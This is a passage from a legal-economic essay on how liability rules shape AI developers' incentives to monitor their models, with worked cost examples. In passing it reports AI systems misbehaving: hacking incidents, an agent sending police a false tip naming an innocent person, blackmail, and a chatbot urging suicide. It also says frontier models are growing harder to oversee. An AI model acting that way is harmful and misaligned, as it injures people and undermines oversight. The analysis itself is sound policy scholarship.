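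If the fix costs only $10m, fixing a model without monitoring it first costs society $12m, compared with $20m for leaving it alone. Due care now requires a developer that hasn't monitored to fix every model. Under the actual-knowledge rule, the developer will therefore monitor, since it can either spend $10m on a fix that its model probably doesn't need or spend $4m to find out and pay for the fix only if necessary, for an average total of $6m. In the original example, ignorance was attractive only because a developer that knew nothing didn't have to do anything.

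The developer's incentive to monitor therefore depends heavily on the cost of the fix. At $17m, an ignorant developer must still fix every model, and monitoring saves it $9.6m. At $19m, it need not fix any, and monitoring would cost it $7.8m for no benefit to itself. The switch comes at $18m, where fixing every model without monitoring costs society as much as doing nothing. Monitoring remains worthwhile for society until the fix costs $70m, so between $18m and $70m the actual-knowledge rule leads the developer to monitor too little. Remedies like halting a release or cutting a model off from the internet could easily fall in that range.

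The $13m column shows a duty to investigate going too far. Society's total cost is $21m with monitoring and $20m if the developer does nothing, so monitoring is not worthwhile. But if a court imposes the duty regardless of cost, a developer that has not investigated must pay for any harm. The developer will therefore monitor, which costs it $19m in total rather than $20m. The $2m difference between its cost with monitoring and society's is the harm that remains after a dangerous model has been fixed, which victims bear if the developer has investigated and taken due care. The full-information rule causes the same excess monitoring, which Kaplow and Shavell identified.

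The excess is small here, and anyone worried about dangerous AI might gladly accept it. It would be larger if the fix worked less well. If the fix left a 40 per cent chance of harm, a developer that had investigated would leave victims to bear $8m of expected harm. It would then pay up to $14m for monitoring worth only $6m to society.

The conditional rule avoids the excess, but it demands the most from the court, which has to know what monitoring would have cost, what it was likely to find and what the developer could have done about it. Strict liability gets the same result without requiring the court to know any of this.

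### When ignorance is cheaper in general

Bajtelsmit and Thistle give a general condition for when the actual-knowledge rule makes ignorance pay. Write x*(d) for the best level of care when an accident would do harm d. Let r be the chance that a model is dangerous, d₁ the harm that a dangerous model would do and d₀ the harm that a safe one would do. A developer that finds out the truth spends x*(d₁) or x*(d₀), depending on the answer, while a developer that doesn't find out spends the amount suited to the average harm. If information is free, ignorance is cheaper whenever

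r·x*(d₁) + (1 − r)·x*(d₀) > x*(r·d₁ + (1 − r)·d₀).

This holds if x* is convex, meaning that the best level of care rises at an increasing rate as the harm grows. If x* is concave, so that care rises at a decreasing rate, the inequality reverses and learning is worthwhile. When monitoring costs money, x* must be concave enough for the gain from learning to cover that cost.

In the running example the fix prevents 90 per cent of the harm, so at $30m it is worth applying only when the harm from a model left alone exceeds about $33m. The average harm is $20m, so an ignorant developer spends nothing. An informed one spends $30m in 20 per cent of cases, or $6m on average, before counting the cost of monitoring. If the fix costs $10m, it is worth applying once the harm exceeds about $11m. The average harm is above that, so an ignorant developer spends $10m, while an informed one spends $2m on average.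 Because the fix is all-or-nothing, spending is neither a convex nor a concave function of harm, and whether information raises or lowers average spending depends on whether the average harm is below or above the threshold.

For precautions that a developer can adjust gradually, concavity may well be normal. For example, if each additional $1m spent on care halves the chance of an accident, doubling the harm raises the best amount to spend on care by only $1m. A developer would then gain by learning about its risks under the actual-knowledge rule, at least if learning cost little.

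The rule therefore does the most damage when a danger is unlikely and the remedy is large and indivisible. Emergent harmful behaviour often fits this description, because any particular kind will seem improbable before anyone has looked for it, and the remedy may be to retrain the model. When the danger is more likely, a developer can have reason to monitor even under the actual-knowledge rule. With the original $30m fix, due care requires fixing the model without monitoring first once the chance of danger exceeds one in three. At 40 per cent, a developer that doesn't monitor must spend $30m, while one that monitors spends $16m on average. A developer therefore has good reason to investigate strong suspicions but can leave faint ones alone.

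Under the actual-knowledge rule, a developer may still monitor to improve its product, but in the original example the improvement would have to bring in more than $10m.

### Insurance can make ignorance comfortable

So far the developer has cared only about average costs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's contribution was to ask what happens when the party that may cause harm dislikes risk and can buy insurance. They think leaving insurance out is unrealistic, and cite research showing that American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets and that over 25 years only 13 cases came to light in which outside company directors had to pay with their own money.

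Suppose a strictly liable developer has no insurance and faces a one-in-five chance of a $100m bill if it doesn't monitor its model. Monitoring lowers both its average cost and its chance of disaster, so a cautious developer has more than one reason to do it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle prove that, without insurance, a party that dislikes risk always gains from free information under strict liability, although it may then take more or less care than is best.

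Now suppose the developer can buy full cover at a fair price, meaning a premium equal to the expected claims. If it doesn't monitor the model, it pays a $20m premium and faces no further cost. If it monitors first, it pays $4m for monitoring and nothing more when the model turns out to be safe. When the model turns out to be dangerous, it also pays $30m for the fix and a $10m premium for the remaining risk, for a total of $44m. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble over which group one will belong to "classification risk". Insurance protects a developer that hasn't monitored from this risk, because insurers charge all such developers the same average price.

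With the original numbers, only an extremely cautious developer would turn down an average saving of $8m to avoid that gamble. But if monitoring costs $11m, it saves only $1m on average, and the developer must choose between a certain $20m bill and a gamble that costs $51m one time in five and $11m otherwise. Many companies would take the certain $20m. In general, an insured developer prefers not to monitor when the expected saving is smaller than what it would pay to avoid the gamble.

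The same can happen under a duty to investigate. An ignorant developer buys insurance for $20m, while a developer that monitors pays either $4m or $34m. Ignorance is less tempting than under strict liability because monitoring costs less on average, at $10m. Insurance makes no difference under the actual-knowledge rule, since developers never owe damages whether they are informed or ignorant. Of the four rules, only the conditional rule ensures that the value of information is never negative.

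Bajtelsmit and Thistle think a strictly liable developer makes the right decision for society when it chooses not to investigate its risks, because they count the developer's dislike of risk as a loss to society and the developer compensates its victims in full. That reasoning doesn't extend to deaths, which money can't compensate for.

They also show how an insurer could remove the problem. In the running example, every developer that takes the policy pays the same $8m. If a developer finds that its model is dangerous and fixes it, the insurer refunds the $30m and covers any harm that still occurs. If a developer takes less care than a dangerous model needs, the policy covers only the harm that a safe model would have done, which here is zero. On average, one in five policyholders will have a dangerous model, so for every five policies the insurer collects $40m and pays out $30m in refunds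 and $10m in claims. A developer that monitors now pays $12m whatever it discovers, which is less than the $20m it would pay by staying ignorant.

The developer must buy this insurance before it checks its model, because a developer that knew its model was safe wouldn't pay $8m for the policy. The insurer must also be able to verify the discovery and the fix, and a developer might exaggerate a danger to get the insurer to pay for work the developer already wanted to do. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that insurers can observe how much care a policyholder takes and whether it is informed about its risk. In an earlier paper about how often accidents happen, they found that when insurers couldn't tell who was informed, finding out was always worthwhile. Insurers usually renew policies every year and can raise the premium after a bad year, which restores some of the reason to be careful.

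How much this matters for AI probably depends on the size of the company. A very large developer whose shareholders own many other companies has little reason to fear a $44m bill, and may behave much as the simpler model predicts. A start-up that could not survive such a bill has a much stronger reason to buy insurance and avoid looking too closely for risks.

### Tests that miss things

In the running example, monitoring always reveals the truth, but real monitoring can miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan of transcripts, for example, caught three of the four hacking incidents. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also assume perfect information, and say only that noisy information would be worth less. But imperfect tests also affect strict liability and negligence differently.

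Suppose the developer can choose between two tests, each costing $4m. One catches every dangerous model and the other catches half of them. Neither raises false alarms. With the better test, a strictly liable developer expects to pay $12m, as before. With the worse test, it has a 10 per cent chance of catching a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance of unknowingly releasing one. It then expects to pay $18m, so it chooses the better test.

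Suppose the same developer now has a duty to investigate, and the court will accept either test as adequate. The better test costs $4m and carries a 20 per cent chance of having to pay for the $30m fix, so its expected cost is $10m. The worse test also costs $4m but carries only a 10 per cent chance of having to pay for the fix, so its expected cost is $7m. The developer therefore chooses the worse test, and the victims' expected harm rises from $2m to $11m even though the developer has done everything the court required.

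The most serious weakness of the duty to investigate as a reason to monitor, it seems to me, is that each dangerous model a test catches adds to the developer's costs. Under strict liability, by contrast, a test is worth more to the developer the more it catches. A court could require the developer to use the test that catches more, but it would have to know that the test existed and how much more it caught.

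The less likely a test is to catch a dangerous model, the less a strictly liable developer gains from using it, and below a one-in-three chance the developer stops using it. Stopping is efficient, but it means that strict liability alone won't produce much monitoring where monitoring methods are poor. The developer might instead spend some of the money it saves on better methods, which strict liability gives it reason to want.

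### Looking more than once

The developer in the example tests its model once, before it decides anything, but in practice a developer that finds nothing must decide whether to test again. Suppose it has used the test that catches half of all dangerous models and found nothing. The chance that its model is dangerous has fallen from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. A second, independent test of the same quality would have about a 5.6 per cent chance of catching a dangerous model and would save $60m if it did, so it would be worth about $3.3m. A strictly liable developer would run the second test if it cost $3m but not if it cost $4m. Under a duty to investigate, the developer would run it only if it expected the court to insist on a second test, whatever the price.

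Information has value only if it comes before a decision it could change, a point Bajtelsmit and Thistle take from Kaplow's earlier work. A developer can still patch, restrict or withdraw a model after release, so late information has some value. But suppose a dangerous model has already done half of its $100m of harm. Fixing it would then cost $30m and reduce the remaining expected harm from $50m to $5m. Learning whether the model is dangerous would be worth $3m, down from $12m at the start, so a strictly liable developer wouldn't pay $4m to find out.

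Early monitoring therefore seems much more worthwhile, but some kinds of emergent behaviour appear only when a model meets real users and real websites. A developer could release a model gradually to discover these behaviours while most of the harm is still avoidable. Strict liability gives it a reason to do so without a court deciding how gradual the release should be.

### Developers that think their models are safe

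All these calculations also assume that the developer estimates the odds correctly. Suppose it believes that its model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous when the true figure is 20 per cent. It then expects not monitoring to cost $5m under strict liability and monitoring to cost $6m, so it doesn't monitor.

In *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, Franzoni (2021) studies cases where the injurer and the victim have different beliefs about the probability of harm. The injurer's beliefs determine how careful it is under strict liability, and the victim's beliefs determine this under negligence. He concludes that negligence is best when the injurer is more worried than the victim, and that strict liability with damages above the victim's actual loss is best when the injurer is less worried. An overconfident developer falls into the second case. If it expected to pay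 double damages, its estimated costs would become $10m if it stayed ignorant and $6.5m if it monitored, so it would monitor.

Negligence doesn't automatically correct a developer's underestimate of the danger, at least when it comes to gathering information. Under a duty to investigate, a developer that puts the danger at 5 per cent compares $5m in expected damages with $5.5m for monitoring and fixing, and risks a lawsuit. A court can base its standard on more realistic beliefs, but the developer still uses its own when deciding whether to comply.

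### Dangers that nobody has thought of

The developer in the running example knows what danger it is looking for, so it can estimate how likely the harm is and how much it would cost, even if those estimates are wrong. But emergent harmful behaviour may be something no one has imagined, and then the developer cannot estimate either.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2019), in *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, analyse this situation and favour negligence. They define unawareness as failing to think of an action or a consequence, or not realising that a known action can lead to a known consequence. When an accident reveals a new possibility, everyone has to revise their beliefs, and the paper assumes that they keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Suppose a developer thought that its model had a 90 per cent chance of being harmless and a 10 per cent chance of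 leaking data. If it then learned of another danger that it put at 20 per cent, the old figures would fall to 72 and 8 per cent.

But the developer can't learn from this method of revision that the new danger should be given 20 per cent. Chakravarty and colleagues argue that a negligence ruling can supply the missing figure. Suppose that an activity does expected harm H when nobody takes care, and that care x costs c(x) and leaves a fraction τ(x) of the harm. The best level of care satisfies c′(x) = −Hτ′(x). If a court announces that level as due care, any company that knows c and τ can calculate H = −c′(x)/τ′(x). For instance, if it costs $50m times x² to remove a share x of the harm, and a court requires companies to remove 20 per cent, they can infer that the expected harm is $20m. Under strict liability a court only orders the defendant to pay, so other companies learn that the harm is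 possible but have to estimate its likelihood themselves.

The argument assumes that a court has worked out the right standard for a danger nobody had heard of before the trial, and has stated it precisely enough for others to calculate from. Chakravarty and colleagues acknowledge that real standards may be less specific. Judges and juries seldom set a standard as exact as "remove 20 per cent of the harm", and competitors would learn very little about how likely the danger was from a verdict that a developer should have tested more carefully. A developer's published account of what went wrong would probably be more useful to them.

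The paper also deals with how knowledge spreads after a danger is discovered, which leaves open who discovers it. A developer that is wholly unaware of a danger expects it to cost nothing, so neither rule gives the developer a reason to look for that danger in particular. But most AI developers know that models sometimes behave unexpectedly, even if they can't say what the next unexpected behavior will be.

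A strictly liable developer has reason to act on that vague knowledge, because it pays for harm whether or not anyone foresaw it. It can treat the 20 per cent in the running example as a rough estimate of the chance that its model has some harmful tendency not on anyone's list, and the same arithmetic then justifies paying people to explore what the model does without a particular failure in mind. Under a duty to investigate, the developer would have reason to do this only if it believed a court would fault it for not searching for an unidentified danger. Its lawyers could show that it had run every test then in use, and the plaintiff would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have gone further.

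## Proving what a developer did, and tracing harm to its model

The calculations so far assume that a court always learns what the developer did and which model caused the harm. In practice, an injured person must prove under either rule that the developer's model caused the injury. Under negligence, they must also prove that the developer's monitoring fell short of due care and that better monitoring would have prevented the injury.

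### Whether the developer looked hard enough

In the running example, a developer under a duty to investigate expects to pay $20m in damages if it doesn't monitor its model, and $10m for monitoring and any fix if it does. But the $20m assumes that courts always recognise inadequate monitoring. If they do so only 40 per cent of the time, expected damages fall to $8m, and the developer saves $2m by not monitoring. The duty gives the developer a financial reason to monitor only if it expects courts to recognise inadequate monitoring more than half the time.

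That is more demanding than it sounds, because plaintiffs who give up or settle cheaply count against it too. Ramakrishnan thinks that when a model has behaved outrageously, the plaintiff will usually find enough evidence of negligence to reach a jury. But he worries that finding it costs money and leaves the result in doubt, which lowers the settlement a plaintiff can expect and may deter some people from suing. If plaintiffs settle for 45 per cent of their losses, the developer faces much the same incentive as if courts found negligence 45 per cent of the time.

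Courts can also make the opposite mistake and blame a careful developer. Schwartz (1998) explains in *Legal Error* that when the only choice is whether to comply with a rule, both kinds of mistake make compliance less attractive. In the example, blaming careful developers matters much less than missing careless ones. A developer that monitors and fixes leaves only $2m of expected harm, so if courts wrongly blamed it half the time, it would pay another $1m on average. Courts would then have to catch 55 per cent of inadequate monitoring instead of 50 per cent.

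It is hard to guess how often courts would catch inadequate monitoring, because nobody has settled what adequate monitoring is. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) says a court would compare the developer with a reasonably prudent AI modeller, who knows the techniques in common use but need not adopt cutting-edge research. This standard works well where a field agrees on good practice, but software engineers have long tried to define reasonable development and still disagree sharply. NIST, the American standards agency, acknowledges in its AI risk framework that experts lack agreed ways of measuring the risks. Choi has some hope that AI developers can agree on good practice, because there are few of them and their methods are similar. Meanwhile, he suggests that courts judge them by the custom of their field, as they judge doctors, while still condemning obviously unacceptable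 practices.

A standard based on industry custom would be easier for courts to apply, but it would give a developer little reason to monitor its models in ways its competitors don't. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that strict liability would provide that reason because it rewards developers for finding new safety practices as well as for following established ones. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A developer could therefore keep running the customary tests while they caught less and less.

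Ramakrishnan argues that a court need not understand the inside of a model. When someone sues an employer for supervising staff badly, the court looks at accident rates and training, and doesn't need to know how the employee's brain works. A court could similarly ask what a developer's policies were and why it decided to release. This argument is persuasive for crude failures, such as cutting a testing programme short, but much less so for a dispute over how many transcripts somebody should have read. The plaintiff in such a dispute needs an expert, and Ramakrishnan himself expects experts to be scarce. Many people at independent testing organisations came from the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to their models.

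### What an unclear standard does to care

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that uncertainty about what a court will demand pushes people toward both more care and less care at the same time.

Their argument can be restated in terms of x, the amount a developer spends on care. The expected harm, L(x), and the chance that a court finds the developer liable, F(x), both fall as x rises, so the developer's expected cost is x + F(x)L(x). At the socially best level of care, another dollar spent prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm. The developer saves only F(x) of that dollar, because it pays for harm only if a court finds it liable. But the extra spending also makes a court less likely to find it liable for the remaining harm, which saves it −F′(x)L(x). The developer takes too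 much care if the two savings add up to more than a dollar, and too little if they add up to less.

Suppose the remaining expected harm is $10m and the developer has a 40 per cent chance of being held liable. Spending another $1m on care prevents $1m of expected harm, which cuts the developer's expected liability by $0.4m. If the spending also lowers the chance of liability by eight percentage points, the developer saves another $0.8m, so it spends the money even though society gains nothing overall. If the chance falls by only three points, the total saving is $0.7m and the developer stops spending too soon.

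Schwartz reports that an unclear standard generally leads to too much care rather than too little, unless opinions about the right standard vary a great deal, as they probably do for monitoring AI. But the effect on a developer's spending depends most on how visibly that spending improves its chances in court. Publishing a battery of tests may improve them considerably, while another month of reading transcripts may not improve them at all. An unclear standard could therefore lead the same developer to overspend on tests and underspend on reading transcripts.

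Courts could respond by requiring more care. Farmer and Pecorino (2014), in *Liability Standards with an Uncertain Outcome at Trial*, find that as the standard of care rises without limit, the results of negligence approach those of strict liability, and that a well-chosen standard can produce at least as much care as strict liability, and possibly more. However, it is hard to choose the right standard for a new kind of monitoring.

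### Whether better monitoring would have prevented the harm

The pull towards too much care depends on a negligent developer paying for all the harm that follows, even harm that due care would not have prevented. Schwartz describes an objection from the legal scholars Grady and Kahan, who hold that a negligent party owes damages only for harm that due care would have prevented. Kahan's example is a fence round a cricket ground. Suppose the best height is ten feet, but every court wrongly demands eleven. An owner who builds ten feet pays only for balls that pass between ten and eleven feet, since anything higher would have cleared the taller fence. The extra foot would cost more than the damage those balls cause, so the owner rightly leaves it off. On this view, people still take too little care when they hope for a lenient court, but they never take too much for fear of an overdemanding one.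 Schwartz finds the argument persuasive in principle, but suspects that courts often ignore the limit when they can't tell what would have happened with due care.

It is hardly ever possible to tell whether monitoring would have prevented an injury. Ramakrishnan reports that Weil uses this difficulty to argue for strict liability. Under negligence, a plaintiff who proves that the developer skipped some safety testing must also prove that the model would not have caused the injury if the testing had been done, perhaps because the developer would have held the model back. Models are so opaque that this may be very hard to prove. Choi likewise expects developers to argue that more safety measures would have made no difference.

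The running example shows how much protection this could give. Suppose the $4m buys monitoring that catches 40 per cent of dangerous models. It is still worth buying, since 8 per cent of the time it catches a dangerous model and saves $60m, an average of $4.8m. If a developer skips it and harm follows, the plaintiff must ordinarily show that monitoring would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Monitoring would have had a 40 per cent chance of revealing the danger, and the fix would then have worked nine times in ten, so the plaintiff would have had only a 36 per cent chance of escaping injury. Every such plaintiff therefore loses, and the developer never pays for skipping monitoring that society needed. The same is true of any $4m method that catches between a third and about 55 per cent of dangerous models, whereas a strictly liable developer would buy any of these methods.

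Ramakrishnan replies that courts are not this rigid. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, judges often presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Juries usually decide breach and causation in one verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness tends to make up for weak evidence of causation.

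His most useful precedent for monitoring is a 1962 case about a sailor lost overboard. Over five hours had passed since the last sighting of him, and the ship's captain decided against a search. Nobody could show that a search would probably have saved the man, yet the court made the defendant pay full damages. If judges treated a developer that didn't monitor its model the same way, the plaintiff with a 36 per cent chance would win.

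But the captain knew that a man was missing. A developer that ran the customary tests and missed something strange has not failed so obviously, and the leniency Ramakrishnan describes usually comes after the plaintiff has made a strong case on breach. Calabresi's reasoning also fits best where the missing precaution was meant to prevent a particular kind of accident, as when a developer skips a standard test for blackmail and its model then blackmails someone. It is less clear what kind of accident a general search for surprises is supposed to prevent.

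### When a model's behaviour is enough to reach a jury

Ramakrishnan therefore proposes what he calls a malfunction doctrine for negligence. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the jury could find for the plaintiff with no other evidence of breach. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. Negligence law already lets juries infer carelessness from certain accidents that seldom happen without it, and product liability has a similar rule for goods that plainly malfunction.

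He offers two ways to define a malfunction, which courts could use together. One covers conduct that causes injury and would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it. The other covers conduct that violates users' or outsiders' clear expectations of safety. A chatbot that urges a user to commit suicide would qualify under either. A chatbot that gives a lawyer the height of nearby bridges for research, with no information that the lawyer is suicidal, would probably qualify under neither. An agent that sent the police a murder tip naming an innocent person might well qualify if the person were arrested.

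A duty to investigate depends heavily on catching careless developers, and the rule makes that more likely. Suppose that without the rule, plaintiffs succeed against 45 per cent of developers that didn't monitor. Not monitoring then costs a developer $9m, which isn't enough to make it monitor. Suppose that with the rule, juries find against 90 per cent of those developers but also, swayed by what the model did, against half of those that monitored properly. Not monitoring now costs $18m and monitoring costs $11m, so the developer monitors. Monitoring saves it $7m, close to the $8m it would save under strict liability.

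Ramakrishnan accepts that his proposal brings negligence closer to strict liability. He defends this by arguing that an egregious malfunction is itself strong evidence of negligence, since the developer either missed a precaution that would have revealed a significant risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the available monitoring is. Suppose half of all developers monitor their models and fix what they find, and the other half don't monitor. Suppose also that unmonitored models cause harm 20 per cent of the time, and that monitored ones do so 2 per cent of the time if monitoring catches every dangerous model. About ten in eleven malfunctions then come from developers that didn't monitor. If the best available monitoring catches only 40 per cent of dangerous models, monitored models cause harm nearly 13 per cent of the time,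 and about four in ten malfunctions come from developers that did everything they could.

So the rule works as a form of negligence for failures that testing would have revealed. For emergent behaviour that current methods usually miss, a jury that infers carelessness from the behaviour will often be wrong, and the developer will in effect be strictly liable. That might not be bad for monitoring, but it removes much of the reason for calling the rule negligence. The main remaining differences from strict liability are that a careful developer can still try to persuade the jury that it took care, and that less flagrant failures, such as a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, stay under the ordinary rules.

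### Tracing the harm to a model

None of this helps a plaintiff who doesn't know which model caused the harm. Weil contrasts AI with climate change, where no one can link a particular flood to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. He expects AI harms to be more traceable to specific systems and their makers, "though not perfectly so".

Monitoring can produce the evidence that ties harm to a developer's model. The Philadelphia police found out who had sent them a false tip only because Anthropic reviewed its records and told them. Suppose victims can trace all the harm done by a monitored model, but only 55 per cent of the harm done by an unmonitored one. A strictly liable developer then expects to pay $12m if it monitors and $11m if it doesn't, so it stops monitoring. Under a duty to investigate, monitoring costs $10m and not monitoring still costs $11m, so the developer keeps monitoring.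 The rules differ because only a strictly liable developer has to pay for the $2m of expected harm that remains after the fix. If victims can trace only 40 per cent of the harm done by an unmonitored model, not monitoring costs $8m and neither rule gives the developer a financial reason to monitor.

The duty's advantage disappears if courts also overlook some inadequate monitoring. Each cell in this table shows the developer's expected cost if it doesn't monitor, followed by its cost if it does.

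| Unmonitored harm that victims can trace | Strict liability | Duty to investigate, courts catch every breach | Duty to investigate, courts catch 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20m / $12m | $20m / $10m | $13m / $10m |
| 70% | $14m / $12m | $14m / $10m | $9.1m / $10m |
| 55% | $11m / $12m | $11m / $10m | $7.2m / $10m |
| 40% | $8m / $12m | $8m / $10m | $5.2m / $10m |

A duty to investigate does better than strict liability only where victims can trace between 50 and 60 per cent of the harm and courts almost never miss a breach. At 55 per cent, courts would have to catch more than nine in ten breaches. Strict liability does better over a wider range, including the 70 per cent row, because courts don't have to establish a breach. Ramakrishnan could answer that courts relax proof of causation for plaintiffs who have shown serious carelessness, so victims would in effect trace more harm under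 negligence. He also says, calling this speculative, that judges might be stricter about causation when applying strict liability. If leniency raised the traceable share from 40 to 55 per cent under the duty but not under strict liability, the duty would work where strict liability fails.

When a model runs on the developer's own servers, usage logs can show what it did, whether or not anyone at the company has read them. Victims should then be able to trace a large share of the harm to the model, once they suspect an AI system was involved and know whom to sue. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such logs of what others do with their copies. If someone uses a downloaded model for a cyberattack, the victims may never establish which model it was. Ramakrishnan points out that requiring victims to prove causation therefore rewards developers for choosing the riskier form of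 release.

He thinks that negligence at least gives the developer some reason not to publish the weights, because a court might find that it had no good reason to publish them. That deterrent seems rather weak. Suppose victims can trace all the harm from a hosted model but only 30 per cent of the harm from a published one. Publishing without monitoring costs the developer $6m under both rules. Hosting the model and monitoring it costs $12m under strict liability and $10m under a duty to investigate, so publishing saves the developer $6m under strict liability and $4m under the duty. The risk of a negligence finding also doesn't deter the developer when victims can't identify the model. Courts have sometimes got round such problems, for example by letting people injured by the drug DES recover from its makers in proportion to market share. But a developer that paid by market share would get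 only part of the benefit of making its own model safer.

### What negligence suits bring to light

A negligence suit examines the defendant's conduct, so it can give the public information that a strict liability suit leaves out. During the 1990s, when several countries were considering changes to medical malpractice law, doctors' organisations lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability. Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), argue that they did so because doctors feared a finding of negligence more than damages, which insurance would pay. A finding of negligence showed future patients that a doctor had practised below the profession's standard, while strict liability would have shown only that a patient had been harmed.

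Jacob and Shapira think this favours negligence for some new and dangerous technologies, where people expect harm and want to know whether it was avoidable. In one of their examples, customers assume that every company suffers attacks by hackers, so they learn more from hearing whether a hacked company had proper safeguards. Similarly, customers can rarely find out for themselves which AI developers look for problems in their models, but they might learn this from a negligence suit.

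Jacob and Shapira's main example is weaker support than it looks, because no negligence suit was needed to establish what happened. After a fatal crash in 2016 involving Tesla's Autopilot, early coverage blamed the car's cameras. Seven months later the federal road safety agency attributed the accident to a driver who had ignored repeated warnings, and press reports turned in Tesla's favour. Jacob and Shapira reply that regulators have too few resources to investigate every accident. They also say that their argument fails where victims can't choose whom to deal with. Hikers, for example, don't look up the records of local hunters. Strangers harmed by an AI agent are in the same position, though the developer's customers may still care about its record.

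*Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule over Strict Liability* (Lando, 2020) gives another reason to expect negligence to produce more information than strict liability. Someone bitten by a dog has every reason to mention whether it was on a leash if the owner pays only for carelessness, but no need to if the owner must pay regardless. An AI developer's victims seldom see such evidence of carelessness. They may have a record of what the model did to them, but any record of whether someone was monitoring it will be in the developer's files, which their lawyers must demand.

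Ramakrishnan doubts that what the public may learn justifies making plaintiffs prove breach when a model has plainly malfunctioned. He thinks it arguably wrong to impose costs and uncertainty on someone with a good claim for that purpose. He also expects lawyers to look for evidence of misconduct anyway, because punitive damages and awards for suffering grow with its seriousness. Adam Raine's parents, for example, allege in their case against OpenAI that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and other plaintiffs have made similar claims. If Ramakrishnan is right about the lawyers, they would do much of this work under strict liability too, and negligence would have less of an advantage than Jacob and Shapira suppose.

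When a developer's neglect is exposed, the damage to its business could make up for some of the difficulty of tracing harm. With 40 per cent of unmonitored harm traceable, a developer under a duty to investigate saves $2m by staying ignorant, but has an 8 per cent chance of losing a suit that reveals its neglect. If it would lose more than $25m in business as a result, it will monitor after all. But a settlement can keep the evidence from the public. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five suits over harm to teenage users of chatbots, including the first major one to get past an early motion to dismiss. Jacob and Shapira would have judges weigh the public's interest before enforcing secret settlements. They also suggest that repeated complaints about the same defect should trigger the release of basic details of earlier ones, so a fifth family's suit might reveal those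 of the previous four.

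## When knowing more makes a developer more liable

Most of the evidence about a model comes from its developer. Monitoring produces test results, flagged transcripts, and staff messages arguing about the findings. An injured person's lawyers can demand these records and use them to prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer took too little care. They may also prove that the developer knew of the danger and went ahead anyway. Courts treat that as conscious disregard of a risk, which can justify punitive damages. A developer that expects lawsuits might therefore decide that it is safer not to monitor its model.

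Every step in this argument is plausible, but a developer has a reason to stay ignorant only if monitoring records would add more to its liability than monitoring takes away. Monitoring reduces liability by preventing accidents, and the developer can also show a jury the records to prove that it was careful. Legal scholars have analyzed this problem for untested chemicals and for companies with dishonest employees.

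### Chemicals that nobody tests

Wagner's (1997) *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* argues that American courts reward chemical manufacturers for ignorance. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause it. If nobody has done the research, the claim fails. The manufacturer is best able to do the research but least wants to. Government laboratories can't make up for the missing research, since each of their studies takes about six to eight years.

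Some of the uncertainty is unavoidable. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others. But much of the uncertainty persists only because no one has run ordinary tests, and courts make the plaintiff bear that uncertainty too. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance" and pairs it with a "penalty for knowledge", because a manufacturer that tests may find a risk that leads to lawsuits and can't rely on good testing to protect it. Some states excuse a manufacturer that did all the research the science of the day allowed, but others don't, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue.

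Suppose a chemical has a 10 per cent chance of causing $500m of disease. If the manufacturer never tests it, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone else's research will let the victims prove their case. The expected harm is $50m, but the manufacturer expects to pay only $2.5m. Halfway through the product's life, it could run a $3m test and, if the chemical proved dangerous, withdraw it and lose $60m in profits. Withdrawing it would prevent half the harm, but the test would let the victims of the other half sue for $250m. On average, testing would make society $16m better off but raise the manufacturer's costs by $31.5m, to $34m.

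The manufacturer in this example is strictly liable, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. That doesn't help them if they can't prove what made them ill. Wagner therefore rejects Shavell's conclusion that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about risks. She thinks the conclusion assumes that victims have some other source of information.

Chemical companies have tested very little. Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 per cent of the chemicals in commerce. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) cites a 1998 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of about 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. The agency found no public toxicity information for nearly half of them and a full set of basic data for 7 per cent. The industry's trade association put the share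 with full screening data at 47 per cent.

These figures don't show how much of the neglect is due to liability. Lin points out that testing is expensive and that companies can't easily profit from the results. Regulation may also discourage testing. In *Commons Ignorance* (2004), Wagner argues that a company that volunteers information about its pollution is more likely to face fines and new restrictions than to be rewarded. In her earlier article, she blames liability rules only "in part".

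The comparison with AI works better for some harms than for others. Wagner's argument concerns diseases that appear long after exposure and have many possible causes. She accepts that it may not hold for injuries that appear at once, or for rare diseases that point to a single substance. An agent that empties a bank account causes an immediate injury, and the victim will at least know that something has happened. A chatbot that gradually worsens some users' mental health is much more like a chemical, because each user's troubles have other possible causes and only a study of many users could separate them. The developer has the conversations such a study would need.

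### When a company polices its own staff

American law traditionally makes a company strictly liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) argued that this liability can discourage the company from monitoring them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) developed the argument and proposed a solution in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*.

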